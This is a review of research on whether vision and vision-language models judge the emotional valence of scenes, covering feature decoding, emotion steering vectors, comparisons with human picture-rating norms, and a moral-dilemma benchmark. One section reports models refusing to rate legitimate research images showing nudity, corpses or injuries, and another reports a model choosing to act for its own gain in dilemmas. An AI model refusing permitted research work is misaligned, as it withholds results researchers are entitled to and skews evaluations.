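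Networks trained with language do better. OpenAI's CLIP learned to match 400 million pictures with their captions. Averaged over the four sets of ratings, the best CLIP network explained 87% of the explainable variance, while the best purely perceptual network explained 73%. Captions might help because they describe events, or because phrases like "a beautiful sunset" give the network emotional labels directly. CLIP also had far more pictures to learn from, which could itself explain the lead. In a family of networks all trained on the same 15 million pictures, matching pictures to captions beat learning from pictures alone by only 4 to 5 percentage points in two of the three network sizes and made no reliable difference in the third. Much of CLIP's lead therefore probably comes from its larger training set.

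### Rooms and streets where nothing happens

If decoding valence required information about events, it should fail on pictures that show no events. In *Organization of Valence and Arousal in Vision–Language Representations of Built Environments*, Yonekura, Kohda and colleagues (2026) introduce EMOIS, an image set that tests this well, although they built it for another purpose. It contains 1,544 photographs of offices, living rooms, shrines, cafés, derelict buildings and other built spaces, none with people or text. About 120 Japanese adults rated the valence of each picture.

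Yonekura and colleagues fitted a linear readout to 80% of the pictures, tested it on the rest, and repeated this with 100 random splits. CLIP's features explained 86.5% of the variance in valence, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.93. Features from two networks trained only to classify images explained 77.6% and 70.7%. The researchers also predicted each picture's rating without fitting any weights, by averaging the ratings of the five pictures with the most similar CLIP features. These predictions had a correlation of 0.914 with the real ratings.

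So valence is very easy to read from a network's features when nobody is in the picture. These ratings describe how the viewer feels about a place, which you can mostly predict from what kind of place it is and how well kept it is. A high decoding score is therefore not evidence that a network represents what is at stake for people.

The same problem affects studies of streets. Tan and Deng (2026), in *Vision Models Predict Urban Scene Appraisal with Limited Neural Alignment*, reanalysed an experiment in which 63 adults viewed and rated street-level photographs of Berlin while scalp electrodes recorded their brain activity. The nine rating scales included valence, stress, safety and beauty. Tan and Deng call these ratings "appraisal", though the participants were evaluating places, not events. The original researchers had chosen the streets for their greenery and building height. The pictures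 contain almost no events, so they provide little test of whether a model judges what happens to people.

Tan and Deng tested how well a linear readout of each set of features predicts the ratings of held-out streets. They also tested how closely the differences between streets in the features match those in the brain. To do this, they measured how different each pair of streets was in the brain recordings and in the model's features, then correlated the two lists of differences. The noise ceiling here is the agreement between one participant's list and the average of everyone else's.

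| Features | Correlation with ratings (best layer) | Share of the neural noise ceiling (best layer) |
|---|---|---|
| SigLIP SO400M (trained on pictures and captions) | 0.87 | 21% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 (trained on pictures and captions) | 0.84 | 34% |
| DINOv2 ViT-B (trained on pictures alone) | 0.81 | 51% |
| Share of the picture taken up by trees, buildings, sky and so on | 0.57 | 31% |
| Strength of edges at each orientation | 0.51 | 36% |
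| Colour and luminance statistics | 0.49 | 23% |
| People's own ratings | – | 14% |

Colour and luminance achieve more than half the best correlation, but they explain 24% of the variance, compared with 76% for the best predictor. The choice of streets probably raises their correlation. Vegetation is effectively absent from 26 of the 55 scenes analysed, so the amount of green in a picture is a good indicator of the kind of street it shows.

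The two columns are not reliably related. The best predictor of ratings matched the brain recordings least well of all the image-based features, but with 55 scenes, most of the differences between models in the right-hand column are too uncertain to interpret. The bottom row shows that people's own ratings matched their own brain activity less closely than any of the models did, so a poor match gives little reason to think that the models reach the right ratings in an inhuman way. The comparison uses only brain activity from roughly the first half-second after the picture appears, and most of what people do to arrive at a rating seems to fall outside that window. Tan and Deng conclude only that accurate predictions are weak evidence about how a model represents a scene.

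### When the people and the setting disagree

Only one group of researchers has applied decoding to pictures in which the valence of the people conflicts with that of the setting, such as people laughing at a funeral. In *Valence of the scene context, not the people in the scene*, an abstract for the Vision Sciences Society's annual meeting, Yargholi, Mertens and colleagues (2025) found that the brain's visual areas, even those that specialise in faces and bodies, represent the valence of the setting and not that of the people. Only the association cortex, which combines information from many sources, had signals that tracked the valence of the people across different pictures.

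They report a similar division among AI models. Existing models for judging the valence of images relied mostly on the setting, while advanced models that combine text and vision also partly captured the valence of the people's interaction.

*Assessing the Alignment of Popular CNNs to the Brain for Valence Appraisal* (Mertens, Yargholi and colleagues, 2025) describes the pictures and the network tests in more detail. There are 48 pictures, 12 for each combination of positive or negative people with a positive or negative setting. A happy wedding party has positive people in a positive setting, while children playing in a war zone are positive people in a negative setting. Fifty participants rated each picture three times, once for the people in it, once for the setting and once for the whole image.

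Mertens and colleagues then fitted readouts on frozen networks that had learned to recognise objects or places, using about 18,000 other photographs of people, each with a rating for the whole image. When people and setting agreed in valence, the readouts' predictions on the 48 pictures correlated well with human ratings. When they disagreed, the predictions tended to follow the setting and often correlated negatively with the valence of the people. A readout that follows the setting will produce this negative correlation automatically, because in these pictures the people are positive exactly when the setting is negative.

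Happy people mostly appear in pleasant places, so a readout can use the setting as a shortcut, and fitting does not penalise it for ignoring faces. Mertens and colleagues could detect this only because the people's mood did not match the setting in half of their test pictures.

The evidence is limited because only 24 pictures have a conflict and the networks are older image classifiers, such as AlexNet and ResNet, with no language training. The brain data are also less clear than the abstract's title suggests. In the conflicting pictures taken alone, signals from the early visual areas didn't predict any of the three kinds of valence.

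A more basic difficulty is that the valence of the setting isn't the same as how the picture looks, and the valence of the people isn't the same as what is at stake for them. Mertens and colleagues' "people" category covers facial expression and posture. Children playing in a war zone look cheerful, but they are in great danger, and the ruins behind them are better evidence of that than their smiles. A model that rates this picture as bad may be right about how things are going for the children. The funeral is less clear, because the death is bad for somebody but perhaps not for whoever is laughing. The 48 pictures cross expression with setting, but a test of whether models follow stakes would have to cross stakes with how the picture looks.

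Still, networks seem able to learn to represent information about people better. *Behavior-Guided Fine-Tuning Makes Vision Models More Human-Like in Social Perception* describes fine-tuning CLIP and several video models on human judgements of social videos. After this training, the models' attention maps highlighted the participants and their actions instead of low-level and background information, and linear readouts of valence improved. The improved readouts are the firmer result because the attention maps were compared only qualitatively.

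### Emotion vectors in vision-language models

Even when linear decoding finds information about valence in a model, it doesn't show whether the model uses that information to answer questions. To find out, researchers have to change the internal features and see whether the answers change.

Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, did this with three VLMs of about 8 billion parameters each: Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Ministral-3. They assembled CMES, a collection covering anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise, from seven sources: three sets of AI-written stories, two sets of real photographs of faces (AffectNet and RAF-DB), one set of AI-generated portraits and one of AI-generated scenes.

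For each model and source, they extracted an emotion vector, which is a direction in the model's internal activity that goes with one emotion. For fear, the procedure is:

1. Run all the fear examples through the model and record the activity about two-thirds of the way through its layers. Average it over the parts of the input that hold the picture or the story, and then over the examples.
2. Do the same for the other five emotions and subtract the average of all six, which leaves what is distinctive about fear.
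3. Run neutral examples through the model, find the main directions in which they differ from one another (enough to cover half of their variance), and remove those directions from the fear vector.
4. Scale the result to length 1.

Xing and colleagues steered a model by adding a multiple of one of these vectors to the activity at every position that holds part of the image. The model was given a photograph of a face and asked how the person feels. In Qwen3-VL, adding an emotion's vector raised the log-probability of that emotion's name by 4.96 on average, equivalent to multiplying its probability by about 140, and made the other emotions less likely. Random directions of the same length had almost no effect. On RAF-DB photographs, steering changed the model's answer about emotion in 47% of cases and its answer about gender in only 2%, so it wasn't simply scrambling the picture.

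Vectors from stories worked about as well as vectors from pictures. Xing and colleagues computed a direction entirely from text about frightened characters, and it made the model read a face as afraid. This is surprising because matching text and image vectors don't point in very similar directions. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was only 0.15 to 0.31. The small part they share may be what affects the answer.

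The vectors depended more on the source of the examples than on the model that processed them. Xing and colleagues compared the arrangement of the six vectors using CKA, a measure that equals 1 when two arrangements are the same apart from rotation and overall size. The median was 0.99 for the same source in different models and 0.90 for different sources in the same model. A second measure, based on the ranking of distances between emotions, gave 0.95 and 0.66. RAF-DB accounted for much of the strongest change. In its vectors, disgust was closer to happiness and fear was closer to anger, while in the other sources disgust was more often near anger and fear near surprise.

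A possible reason is that a fear vector captures whatever distinguishes the fear examples from the rest of that source, including how people labelled the faces and how the photographs look. All three models process the same examples, so they pick up the same peculiarities. Agreement between models is therefore weak evidence that a vector captures only the emotion.

### Do generated fear scenes share a palette?

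The AI-generated scenes raise this problem most directly. Xing and colleagues' prompt for these scenes names a topic, gives the emotion as the "atmosphere", and specifies the lighting separately. The separate instruction should help if they varied the lighting independently of the emotion. But image generators learn from pictures in which frightening places tend to be dark, so the word "fear" may produce fog, shadows and muted colours even when the prompt asks for soft daylight. If so, the fear vector for scenes would encode colours and lighting as well as emotional meaning.

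The extraction procedure would remove only some of this. Subtracting the average of the six emotions removes whatever they have in common, but a palette specific to fear would remain. Removing the main directions among neutral pictures would remove brightness only if brightness is one of the main ways those pictures differ.

The results with text are the best evidence that the vectors don't only represent how a picture looks, since a story has no colours. Xing and colleagues also rotated the story vectors to line up with the image vectors for five emotions, and the same rotation worked better than chance for the sixth. This held for the generated scenes as well as for the generated portraits and AffectNet. However, stories about fear are full of dark corridors and night-time streets, so a text vector may carry some of the same visual associations as an image vector. The cosine similarity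 between a scene vector and its matching text vector is also only 0.15 to 0.31, which means the text vector accounts for about 2% to 10% of the scene vector's squared length. Some of the remainder presumably reflects general differences between reading and looking, and some of it could be palette.

The main steering experiments tested models on faces, with questions about how the person feels. They show that the vectors affect how a model reads an expression, but not whether they affect its judgment of how things are going for someone in a wider scene.

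A direct check would be easy, especially since Xing and colleagues plan to release their prompts, random seeds and vectors. Researchers could measure the brightness and colour of the generated scenes for each emotion, then darken neutral photographs and see how far their features move along the fear vector. If darkening a photograph of an empty kitchen moved its features nearly as far as adding an intruder with a knife, the vector would be a poor measure of danger.

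## Vision-language models compared with human norm ratings

Researchers can also compare a VLM's ratings directly with the human norms, without using its internal features. The models' ratings match people's closely on valence, but much less closely on surprise and arousal. The weaker results could mean that the models depend on how pictures look, but they are also consistent with several other explanations.

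### Sixteen models and three picture sets

Nowicki, Marciniak and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Affect Analysis*, tested 16 VLMs, from small open models to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro. They used 692 pictures from IAPS, 504 from NAPS, and 480 from LAI-GAI, a library of AI-generated images designed to evoke twelve emotions.

All 16 models named the one emotion that each picture would mainly evoke, and seven also rated the pictures. For the ratings, the prompt told the model that it was an affective scientist, defined the emotion or dimension, and asked how strongly the picture would evoke it "in an average person". The model could answer only with a number. The researchers averaged 50 answers per picture and scale, roughly the number of people who had rated each picture.

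This table gives the average correlation with human ratings across the seven models, with the lowest and highest in brackets. "Human ceiling" refers to the noise ceiling, which Nowicki and colleagues could not estimate for NAPS.

| Scale | IAPS | Human ceiling, IAPS | NAPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valence | 0.84 (0.82–0.87) | 0.97 | 0.89 (0.83–0.93) |
| Fear | 0.82 (0.76–0.88) | 0.95 | 0.84 (0.76–0.90) |
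| Disgust | 0.81 (0.74–0.88) | 0.97 | 0.85 (0.80–0.92) |
| Anger | 0.70 (0.56–0.84) | 0.96 | 0.63 (0.43–0.84) |
| Arousal | 0.52 (0.48–0.58) | 0.85 | 0.52 (0.08–0.74) |
| Surprise | 0.39 (0.19–0.59) | 0.92 | 0.54 (0.15–0.82) |

LAI-GAI has separate scales for positive and negative feelings, and the average correlation between model and human ratings was 0.96 on both. For arousal it was only 0.44, though people also agreed less with each other about arousal, which set a ceiling of 0.69.

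The valence correlations are far higher than those from Redies and colleagues' thirteen image properties, which reached 0.24 for IAPS and 0.38 for NAPS on larger selections from the same sets. The models therefore can't be relying mostly on colour, brightness and edges, but they could be relying mostly on objects and settings. A simple readout of CLIP's features reached about 0.93 on photographs of buildings and rooms with nobody in them.

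The models also tended to overestimate how strongly people react, which can happen even when the correlation is high. Telling one of them, Gemma 3 27B, to use the top of the scale sparingly cut its average error on IAPS from 1.41 to 1.17 points, while its average correlation barely changed (0.71 to 0.70). The overestimation seems to come partly from how a model uses the scale.

### Why anger and surprise score badly

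When the models had to name a single emotion, they did worst on anger and surprise in the two photographic sets. Nowicki and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine how often a model is right when it chooses a label with how many of the pictures with that label it finds:

F1 = 2 × correct choices / (times the model chose the label + pictures that have the label)

People put anger first for 22 IAPS pictures. GPT-5.4 chose "anger" for 11 pictures, and 3 of those matched the human ratings, so its F1 score for anger is 2 × 3 / (11 + 22) = 0.18, or 18%. Averaged over the 16 models, F1 for anger was about 12% on both IAPS and NAPS. The average for surprise was about 12% on IAPS and 11% on NAPS, and for happiness it was 78% on IAPS and 85% on NAPS.

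Nowicki and colleagues explain this with appraisal theory. Disgust and fear often have visible causes, such as a wound or a snake, whereas anger depends on who is responsible for an event and surprise on what the viewer expected. Emotions that depend on such context should therefore be harder for a model to infer from a picture.

The anger scores are weak evidence for this because only 22 pictures in IAPS and 7 in NAPS have anger as their top emotion. Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 18% for anger on NAPS by identifying one of the seven. Gemini 3 Flash scored zero for anger on both sets, yet its anger ratings correlated 0.84 with people's on both, about as well as its disgust ratings on IAPS (0.86). It generally gave higher anger ratings to pictures that make people angrier, but it rated some other emotion highest.

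Surprise is better evidence, since most models did badly on it in both tasks, but the human labels are odd. Of the 61 IAPS pictures where people rated surprise highest, GPT-4.1 refused to answer for 21 because of nudity or sexual content. Nowicki and colleagues suggest that raters of one such picture chose surprise partly because the list had no label for sexual arousal. When all the pictures GPT-4.1 refused are removed, the average surprise correlation of the other five non-reasoning models rises only from 0.33 to 0.38, so these pictures explain little of the models' poor results on surprise.

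A model that relied on appearance would produce much the same pattern. Pictures of wounds resemble one another, as do pictures of snakes, so a model could score well on disgust and fear by recognising their usual appearance. Surprising pictures have no usual appearance. They show something that doesn't belong, such as a cow in a lift, and detecting it requires knowledge of what normally happens in lifts.

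Still pictures may also lack the information needed to assign blame. They often don't show who caused an injury or whether it was deliberate, so even a model that reasoned perfectly about blame would have to guess. This probably explains why people so rarely put anger first.

It explains the surprise ratings less well. People saw the same still pictures as the models, and the averages of two groups of raters correlated 0.92. Averaging hides a lot of disagreement. If each group had 30 people, the standard formula implies that two individual raters would correlate only about 0.28. But the models had to predict the average, which is predictable from the picture and general knowledge. The models also differed widely on the same NAPS pictures, with surprise correlations from 0.15 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B to 0.82 for Gemini 3 Flash, so the weaker models were missing something that the stronger one could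 infer.

A low correlation with people's arousal ratings isn't good evidence that a model relies on looks either. On NAPS, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's arousal ratings correlated 0.08 with people's, while predictions from the thirteen image properties correlate about 0.36. The comparison is a little unfair, because researchers fitted those predictions to human ratings and gave the model no such training. But a model whose ratings varied with looks the way people's do would have done better than this one.

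Nowicki and colleagues ran their newest models in March 2026. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest average correlation on both photographic sets. Its gains over Gemini 2.5 Flash were largest on surprise, so models released since then may well have narrowed the gap further.

### Other comparisons and where they disagree

In *Artificial intelligence can emulate human normative judgments on emotional visual scenes*, Romeo and Testolin (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion with older models. They asked GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to "pretend to be a human subject" and rate NAPS pictures, repeating each question ten times. They used all 1,356 pictures for valence, arousal and the urge to approach or avoid, and 510 for the six emotions. GPT-4o did best, with rank correlations of 0.77 to 0.91 on the first three scales and 0.79 to 0.90 on the emotions.

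GPT-4o's lowest rank correlation for any emotion was 0.79, whereas the later GPT-4.1 scored only 0.65 for surprise in Nowicki and colleagues' test, which used almost the same number of pictures and the same human norms. Part of the difference may come from the statistic, because rank correlation depends only on the order of the pictures, while the ordinary correlation that Nowicki and colleagues used also depends on the distances between ratings. Romeo and Testolin also computed intraclass correlations, which depend on those distances too. By that measure, GPT-4o scored 0.67 for surprise, 0.71 for anger and 0.74 for fear, well below its scores for disgust (0.85), sadness (0.87) and happiness (0.90). The low score for fear doesn't fit the idea that emotions with visible causes are easy to judge.

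GPT-4o's valence ratings agreed with human ratings about equally well for pictures of people and faces (intraclass correlation 0.93) and for landscapes (0.94). The frozen networks in Conwell and colleagues' study, by contrast, predicted ratings of landscapes much better than ratings of people. The two studies used different pictures and statistics, but VLMs seem to pick up information about people that older image classifiers missed, which could be about events or facial expressions.

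GPT-4o's emotion ratings were further from the human average on pictures where people's ratings varied more (a correlation of 0.69). This would be expected if some pictures are ambiguous. The correlation may also be partly an artefact, because when nearly everyone answers "not at all", the ratings vary little and are easy to predict.

Bhattacharyya and Wang (2025), in *Evaluating Vision-Language Models for Emotion Recognition*, are much more negative, calling VLMs "inept" at predicting the emotions that images evoke. They gave seven models, including GPT-4o, five sets of web photographs and art and asked for one emotion label. GPT-4o's F1 scores were:

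| Picture set | GPT-4o's F1 |
|---|---|
| Emotion6 | 0.64 |
| EmoSet-Hard | 0.50 |
| ArtPhoto | 0.45 |
| FI-Hard | 0.42 |
| Abstract | 0.20 |

Two of the sets are deliberately difficult. Bhattacharyya and Wang trained an image classifier on the full EmoSet and FI collections, then kept only the pictures it got wrong or classified with less than 80% confidence. This removes many pictures that look typical of their emotion, so the test is harder for a model that relies on shortcuts. It also raises the share of pictures with wrong labels. When human raters reviewed about 500 of the models' errors, they usually preferred the original label if the model had confused a positive emotion with a negative one. If the model had chosen a closely related emotion, such as anger instead of fear, they preferred the model's label more often than the original.

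The Abstract set is the most informative here because its paintings show no recognisable people or objects, so a model has only colour, line and composition to go on. All seven models did badly, with F1 scores from 0.08 to 0.27, when guessing among the eight labels would be right about one time in eight. In the review of errors, human agreement was more reliable on this set than on any other. If the models mainly judged emotion from colours and shapes, they should have done better on Abstract. However, abstract paintings are unusual, and a model could fail on them and still give too much weight to gloomy lighting in a photograph.

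The two studies also seem to disagree about how much prompts matter. Bhattacharyya and Wang found that scores fell sharply when they told models to be optimistic or pessimistic. With a pessimistic persona, the models gave nearly every picture a negative label, most often sadness. Nowicki and colleagues tried 13 changes to their rating prompt on two models, and neither model's average correlation on any picture set varied by more than 0.03. Their personas, such as a psychologist, a study participant or a man, gave the models no reason to rate pictures more positively or negatively.

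Two of those 13 changes are relevant to how the picture looks. One told the model to notice subtle cues, including aesthetics, and the other told it to consider only the content of the picture. Neither made much difference. Perhaps looks had little effect to begin with, or perhaps a model can't ignore them when told to. The instruction about content may also have been too vague, since its main purpose was to separate the emotion from the numerical scale.

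Studies disagree on the direction of the models' bias. Romeo and Testolin, like Nowicki and colleagues, found that models overestimate the strength of emotions. But *Comparing ChatGPT and human ratings of affective images*, which used the MATTER picture set, reports that ChatGPT-4 rated images as less positive and less arousing than people did. If average ratings shift this much with the model, scale and prompt, they are poor evidence of what a model has detected in a picture.

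### Do models keep "beautiful" and "pleasant" apart?

Beauty depends partly on light, colour and composition. A model that rated beauty instead of valence would therefore score a beautifully lit photograph of a flood too favourably.

Chen, Han and colleagues (2025), in *From Pixels to Feelings*, tested 13 models on CogIP-Bench, which has 120 test images each for aesthetics, emotional valence, funniness and memorability. The rank correlations for the first two were:

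| Model | Aesthetics | Emotional valence |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.20 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5 | 0.46 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4o | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| LLaVA 1.6 (Mistral 7B) | 0.60 | 0.38 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro does well on valence and badly on aesthetics, but this doesn't establish that it separates the two. The aesthetics scores come from another AI model rather than directly from people. That model, the LAION aesthetic predictor, adds a small readout to CLIP's features and was trained on ratings from a photography website. Gemini 2.5 Pro may disagree with the predictor because its aesthetic ratings are closer to people's. The two columns also use different images, so they can't show whether a model gives the same picture different scores for beauty and valence.

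Chen and colleagues provide a baseline for valence, a simple readout of CLIP's features trained on 800 of their images. It scored 0.59, and GPT-5 scored only 0.07 higher. With 120 test images, a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

In *Interoceptive Divergence in Aesthetic Evaluation and Implications for Human-AI Alignment*, Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi (2026) collected beauty and emotion ratings for 347 photographs. They compared the ratings of 511 Japanese participants with those of GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. For both people and models, pictures rated more beautiful were also rated higher for joy and satisfaction and lower for disgust. A model whose beauty and emotion ratings were unrelated would therefore differ from people.

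People and models differed on other emotions. People rated pictures that evoked more sympathy or surprise as less beautiful, but the models showed either no relationship or a strong positive one. All the models rated pictures that evoked more awe or entrancement as more beautiful, while people showed no significant relationship. Sympathy is the most relevant of these emotions, since we usually feel it for someone who is badly off. The models' results for sympathy could mean that they separate beauty from misfortune better than people do, or that they treat "sympathy" as a warm, pleasant word.

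The method may have caused some of these differences. Each participant picked only their three strongest emotions for a picture, whereas the models rated all 32, so mild awe would appear in a model's ratings but often not in a person's choices.

Abe and colleagues also found that how much annotators liked a photograph's content predicted both people's and models' beauty ratings better than composition, light or colour did. This doesn't show that looks are secondary, because someone may like a photograph's content partly because the photograph is beautiful. To find out whether models confuse beauty with valence, researchers would need pictures in which the two conflict.

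### Refused pictures

Some models refuse to rate pictures with certain kinds of content. GPT-4.1 refused 34 IAPS pictures, all with nudity or sexual content. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused 58 from IAPS and 15 from each of the other sets, including pictures that also showed corpses, mutilation and a bloodied child. It refused 16 of the 67 IAPS pictures that people found mainly disgusting. Many of the refused pictures are therefore among those with the highest stakes for the people in them.

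Refusals can make a model look better than it is. Gemini 2.5 Flash had an average F1 of 66.9% on the IAPS pictures it accepted, with each emotion weighted by its number of pictures. Gemini 3 Flash scored 68.5% on the full set, a lead of 1.6 points. On the 634 pictures that both models processed, its score was 71.8% and its lead was 4.9 points. Romeo and Testolin also encountered refusals, and after repeating refused questions up to five times, they still discarded an average of 6% of Claude's responses. GPT-5.4 and both Gemini 3 models refused nothing, so this problem may be shrinking.

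### Exposure to the ratings in training

A model could also agree with the norms because it learned them in training. Romeo and Testolin think this is extremely unlikely for NAPS, since researchers have to request the pictures. It is more likely for IAPS, which is decades old and has public ratings, though a model would need to have seen each picture with its score. Bhattacharyya and Wang acknowledge that their web images may be in the training data and that nobody outside OpenAI can check this for GPT-4o.

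Nowicki and colleagues found that model ratings correlated more closely with human ratings on LAI-GAI, the newest image set, than on IAPS, the oldest. The average correlation across all scales was 0.82 on LAI-GAI and 0.71 on IAPS. If the models had memorised the human scores, agreement should have been closest on the oldest set. This is only weak evidence against memorisation, because LAI-GAI also has simpler images and different scales.

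Nowicki and colleagues also found that the newest models got better at naming emotions on IAPS and NAPS but worse on LAI-GAI, which could suggest that they had learned the older norms. The researchers suggest instead that reasoning helps with ambiguous photographs but leads to second-guessing on simple ones. Gemini 3 Flash, though, seems to have chosen other positive labels over "joy". People put joy first for 150 of the 480 LAI-GAI images, and the model chose it for only 26. That difference accounts for nearly all of its decline from Gemini 2.5 Flash, and its joy ratings still correlated 0.95 with people's.

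### Predicting an average viewer

All of these comparisons are limited because their prompts ask about a viewer's reaction, which can reasonably depend on how the picture looks. Romeo and Testolin note that the models often described their answers as guesses about how people would typically respond. A model could make such a guess without working out what the event means for anyone in the picture.

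The question put to human raters also differs between picture sets. IAPS raters reported their own feelings, while NAPS raters completed the sentence "You are judging this image as…" on a scale from very negative to very positive. NAPS raters could therefore rate a picture of a famine very negative even if it left them unmoved. Nowicki and colleagues told models to rate the emotion a picture evokes and not the emotion people in it display, and the correlations hardly changed. Neither the human raters nor the models were asked how well or badly things were going for the people shown.

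## Moral Dilemma Simulation: changing the stakes in words and in pictures

The comparisons with norm ratings used whatever stakes the pictures happened to contain. In *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) controlled the stakes with the Moral Dilemma Simulation (MDS), a program they built to generate moral dilemmas and present each one as text or as a picture. They tested six VLMs, and most gave much less weight to the number of lives at stake when the dilemma came as a picture than when it came as text. However, the pictures also contain the dilemma in writing, so the cause of the difference is hard to identify.

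### How the program makes a dilemma

MDS has 23 basic dilemmas. Yang and colleagues classify them using Moral Foundations Theory, which divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Some dilemmas set lives against lives, such as the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone diverts it towards another victim. Others set one concern against another, such as whether to ignore a theft of food that would keep a dying stranger alive (care against authority). To make one sample, the program:

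1. chooses a dilemma and sets its variables, for example five people on one track and one on the other;
2. fills in a text template, which GPT-4.1-mini rewrites as a paragraph ending in a yes-or-no question;
3. draws the characters and objects in the style of a simple video game, with random backgrounds and positions;
4. adds the paragraph to the picture, with small icons for the characters it mentions;
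5. saves a file that records the value of every variable.

Most of the variables have a counterpart in appraisal theory:

| Variable | What changes | Closest appraisal term |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved and sacrificed | How many die if the decision-maker acts, and how many otherwise | Goal congruence, added up over everyone involved |
| Intention of harm | Whether harming the victim is the means of saving the others or a side effect | Agency |
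| Personal force | Whether the decision-maker harms the victim directly or through something like a switch | Agency |
| Self-benefit | Whether the decision-maker gains from acting, for example by getting a bonus | Goal relevance and congruence for the decision-maker |
| Type of moral conflict | Which of the five concerns are at odds | Norm compatibility |
| Character traits | Species, skin colour, gender, age, profession, wealth, health and education | None (they affect whose wellbeing counts) |

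Intention, personal force and self-benefit are each either present or absent, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions of a dilemma.

These questions fit appraisal theory only loosely because they are about what the model would do ("Will you press the button?"), not how bad the event is for anyone. A model that always refused to kill would give the same answer whether acting saved one life or ten, even if it judged ten deaths to be far worse. So when a model's answer doesn't change with the number of lives at stake, the model may be following a rule or failing to register the stakes.

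The 84,240 samples form three subsets:

| Subset | Samples | Dilemmas | What varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | 2,105 | Nine, all lives against lives | The ratio of lives saved to lives sacrificed, from 1:10 to 10:1 |
| Single Feature | 71,895 | All 23 | One character trait at a time, with equal numbers on each side |
| Interaction | 10,240 | The trolley problem | The ratio together with skin colour, gender and profession |

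### Text, caption and image modes

In text mode, the model receives only the paragraph. In image mode, it receives the picture with the paragraph on it. In caption mode, the model first describes the picture and transcribes the writing, then answers using only its description and transcript. All three prompts include the instruction to answer "with only yes or no".

Yang and colleagues attribute any difference between text and caption modes to the extra detail in the captions, and any difference between caption and image modes to visual processing. But the second comparison changes two things, because caption mode both removes the scene and turns the pictured writing back into ordinary text.

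### Changing the number of lives

The Quantity subset gives the clearest results. With text, LLaMA-3.2-90B chose to act about 10% of the time when acting would sacrifice ten people for each one saved, and about 60% of the time when it would save ten for each one sacrificed. With images, it chose to act 30–35% of the time at every ratio. The ratios average about 300 samples each, so the five-point spread with images could easily be chance.

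Yang and colleagues summarise each model's sensitivity as the slope of a straight line. They plot the probability of acting against the net benefit, which is lives saved minus lives sacrificed with the ratio in its simplest form. It runs from −9 for 1:10 to +9 for 10:1. For LLaMA, the end points alone give these rough slopes:

text: (0.60 − 0.10) / 18 ≈ 0.028 per life

image: at most (0.35 − 0.30) / 18 ≈ 0.003 per life

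By this measure, LLaMA loses about nine-tenths of its sensitivity to the numbers. The other models vary a good deal:

| Model | Text | Image |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | More willing to act as the ratio improves | Slope collapses, with little difference between saving one life and saving five |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | More willing to act as the ratio improves | Closer to its text answers than the 8B model |
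| GPT-4o-mini | More willing to act as the ratio improves | Slope collapses |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | More willing to act as the ratio improves | Slope stays high |
| LLaVA-v1.6-34B | Acts about 10% of the time, with a slope near zero | Acts nearly 100% of the time, whatever the ratio |

Answers in caption mode were mostly similar to answers in text mode.

LLaVA, which Yang and colleagues call the most extreme case, had almost no sensitivity to lose. Its answers changed from nearly always "no" to nearly always "yes". Since "yes" means acting, the test can't distinguish a new willingness to sacrifice people from a tendency to answer "yes" to questions about pictures. Asking "Will you leave the trolley on its track?" in half of the samples would separate the two.

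LLaMA's result is puzzling in a different way. The models ran at temperature 0, so they gave their most likely answer each time, and 30–35% should mean that LLaMA said yes to about a third of the samples. Something other than the ratio must have determined which ones. It could be the type of dilemma, the wording or something in the picture, but the published curves don't show which.

### Intention, self-benefit and character traits

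Yang and colleagues estimated how much the presence of each of two factors, self-benefit and intention of harm, changes the log-odds of acting. A negative number means the factor makes the model less likely to act. If a model would otherwise act half the time, an effect of −0.42 lowers this to about 40%, and an effect of +0.46 raises it to about 61%.

| Factor and model | Text | Caption | Image |
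|---|---|---|---|
| Harm as a means, LLaMA-3.2-90B | −0.42 | −0.24 | +0.06 |
| Harm as a means, GPT-4o-mini | Not significant | −0.02 | +0.15 |
| Self-benefit, LLaVA-v1.6-34B | −0.17 | −0.05 | +0.46 |

With text, LLaMA tended to avoid using one person's death as the means of saving others, but this tendency disappeared with images. More than a third of the change had already happened in caption mode, where the model answers from words alone, so vision can't fully explain it. On self-benefit, the two Qwen models changed across modes in a similar way to LLaVA, while Gemini chose to act for its own gain more often than the others in every mode.

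Nearly all of the models' preferences between characters also shrank towards zero with images. With text, the models had generally favoured humans over animals, the young over the old, civilians over criminals, women over men and the poor over the rich. Yang and colleagues describe this change as a collapse of social values. Treating men's and women's lives alike is hardly a moral failure, but losing the distinction between people and animals is more worrying.

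The results from the Interaction subset do not necessarily contradict this. For Qwen3-VL-8B, character traits accounted for 58% of the measured influence on answers in caption mode and 95% in image mode, while the share for numbers fell from about 22% to under 5%. Because these are shares of a total, the share for traits rises when the effect of numbers shrinks, even if traits matter no more than before.

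### Does the dual-process explanation fit?

Yang and colleagues explain their results with dual-process theory, the idea that people think in two ways, one fast and intuitive and the other slow and deliberate. They propose that pictures activate something like intuition in a VLM, while text leads to more careful reasoning. They also suggest that safety training, which mostly uses text, may not carry over to images, and that conspicuous visual details may push the model to react to what it sees.

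The psychologist Joshua Greene developed the best-known application of the theory to morality. *On the Wrong Track*, a critical discussion of Greene's model, separates it into two claims. One is that automatic processing produces deontological judgments, which forbid acts such as killing whatever the result. The other is that controlled processing produces utilitarian judgments, which compare outcomes. The models' weaker response to numbers fits a shift from controlled to automatic processing. But that shift should also make models more reluctant to use a person as a means, and LLaMA and GPT-4o-mini became less reluctant. Yang and colleagues count both changes as signs of intuition, so it is hard to say what result would count against their explanation.

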